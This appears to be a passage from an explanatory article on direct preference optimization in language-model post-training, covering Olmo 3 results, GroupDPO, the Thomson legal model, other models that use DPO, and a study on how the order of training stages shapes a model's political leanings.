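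| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

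The Instruct models gained far more from DPO in mathematics than the Think models, which had already learned long reasoning through SFT. DPO raised IFBench scores for the Instruct models but lowered them for the Think models. Its gains in chat didn't always last. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 percent after DPO but was back at 69.1 by the end of the longer Olmo 3.1 run.

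Another argument for the DPO stage is that a DPO run takes much less compute than a reinforcement learning run. At 32 billion parameters, a complete search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run, so no run used more than about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning run used 224 GPUs for about five days, or roughly 27,000 GPU-hours, mostly to generate long answers. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the pairs with Qwen3, but the team could reuse those pairs for every run.

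### Using more than one pair per prompt

Other researchers have used Olmo 3's SFT models to try to improve the DPO stage. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained on groups of up to eight good and eight bad answers to each prompt instead of one pair. They used a reward model to choose the groups for general prompts and a program to separate right answers from wrong ones for mathematics.

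Comparing many answers at once normally takes a lot of memory, because the gradient for each answer depends on the scores of the others. Leng and colleagues first score the whole group without computing gradients. They use the scores to calculate how strongly to push each answer's probability up or down, then train on the answers separately with those weights fixed. This gives the same gradient with much less memory.

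They report that groups consistently beat single pairs, offline and online, and that a likelihood term on the good answers was essential to keep training stable. Lanchantin and colleagues had gained little from using every pair, but the two studies used different models and losses, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

### Thomson and the case of a model that already reasons

Olmo 3's developers trained their own base model, but many organizations start from a published model that has already been through SFT and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* describes one such project at Thomson Reuters, a news and legal-information company, in partnership with Imperial College London. The developers started the larger Thomson model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and used two DPO stages instead of a separate SFT stage.

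DPO might suit this situation because Qwen3.5 could already reason. Training it to imitate outside answers might have damaged its existing abilities, as further SFT did to Olmo 3's in an ablation. Avoiding such damage was one of Thomson's main aims. The project's training ranged from correcting local errors to full reinforcement learning on research tasks, in which the model searches for sources and writes a cited report.

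The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, though total development cost about $40 million. Some scores before and after all the training were:

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson 1.0 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Harvey legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Tax research reports | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
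| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Programming | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 93.4 |

Thomson improved greatly at legal work, with small losses in mathematics and somewhat larger ones in programming, so the recipe preserved most of what Qwen3.5 could do. Thomson is good evidence that a serious project chose DPO for this purpose in 2026. But the scores reflect the combined effects of DPO, additional training on text, reinforcement learning and new data, so they can't show how much worse Thomson would have been if its developers had used SFT instead of DPO or had gone straight to reinforcement learning.

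### Other models and services that use DPO

DPO now has several uses. Lambert's course slides list Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, along with Olmo 3. Mistral AI's Ministral 3 and OpenAI's fine-tuning service add two more uses. For each, the table also names the most relevant experiment from other work.

| | Use of DPO | Most relevant experiment |
|---|---|---|
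| SmolLM3 | On reasoning traces after SFT, with no reinforcement learning | Olmo 3's comparison of DPO with more SFT |
| LFM2 | Length-normalized DPO on semi-online data, before RLVR | Lanchantin and colleagues on refresh intervals; Tülu 3's tests of length normalization |
| Nemotron 3 | One offline stage that combines DPO with a loss for single answers labeled good or bad | Nemotron-4's scores before and after DPO |
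| Ministral 3 | Online, with a reward model ranking two answers from the policy | Lanchantin and colleagues on online DPO |
| OpenAI's service | Adapting a finished model to a customer's own preference pairs | Depends on the customer's data |

The evidence applies most closely to SmolLM3. Geng and Lambert write that its developers arrived at much the same kind of preference pairs as Olmo 3's developers. In Olmo 3's ablation, its pairs raised the average score by 2.6 points with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For LFM2 and Ministral 3, the evidence supports fresh answers in general, but it comes from experiments on a different model with 8 billion parameters.

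Nemotron 3 has the weakest support of the four models. In Nemotron-4, one round of DPO barely changed the scores, and the new stage uses a different loss and a reward model that writes out its judgment. Lambert lists these uses without scores from before and after the DPO stage, so his list shows that developers still used DPO but not how much it improved their models.

### How the order of stages affects a model's opinions

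Moving DPO to a different point in the training pipeline changes more than mathematics and programming benchmarks measure. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of DPO and GRPO affects a model's opinions. They used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They wrote 25 versions of each training question and varied the share of answers that came from one group between 0 and 100 percent.

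Liu and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The training answers were evenly balanced between groups in every stage except the last. The researchers then measured whether each model exaggerated the imbalance in its final-stage data. For example, if 70 percent of those answers came from one group and the model sided with that group 85 percent of the time, it had amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

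All five sequences amplified imbalances on questions the training had covered. The two that ended in GRPO amplified them less than SFT alone or the sequences that ended in DPO, and SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified them least. The sequence affected amplification more than the model or the topic did. Having the models reason before answering also reduced the amplification.

Some of GRPO's apparent fairness may reflect how little the model changes during GRPO training. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that GRPO often samples the same answer many times, which provides little training signal. A model that learns little in this last stage will stay close to the balanced opinions it had before.

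A second experiment supports that reading. Liu and colleagues used SFT to give Llama 3.1 8B various political leanings, then tried to remove them with further training. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced answers returned every version to the political center, while DPO on balanced answers left the models close to their initial leanings. For some initial leanings, no mixture of answers could restore balance when the training sequence included GRPO. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO preserved the most of the initial leaning.

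The DPO result follows from the method's closed-form solution. If two answers win equally often, their rewards are equal, and the best policy is the reference model. If the reference model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the second must win a share σ(β log 9) of the comparisons for the two to become equally likely. That share is 55 percent when β is 0.1 and 90 percent when β is 1.

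Leanings acquired early were also harder to dislodge. In the two-stage sequences, an intervention meant to override the model's view changed 2 percent of answers if the model had leaned Republican from the first stage, and 10 percent if it had been neutral at first. The questions were multiple-choice with only two competing views, so the results may not hold in ordinary conversation. But a developer who plans to correct a bias late in training has reason to check whether DPO or GRPO can still correct it, especially since smaller models in the study picked up such leanings from a larger model's answers to unrelated tasks.

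### Lambert's assessment in 2026

Lambert worked on Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he has seen DPO in both its early and later roles. In his slides, he argues that DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He says it still works elsewhere, but that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

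This is testimony from an experienced practitioner, who presents it as a set of hypotheses. Olmo 3's ablations support his claim about his own team's recipe, where DPO helped before and after reinforcement learning. His claim about the best models depends on what other laboratories do, and they have published few experiments that could test it.
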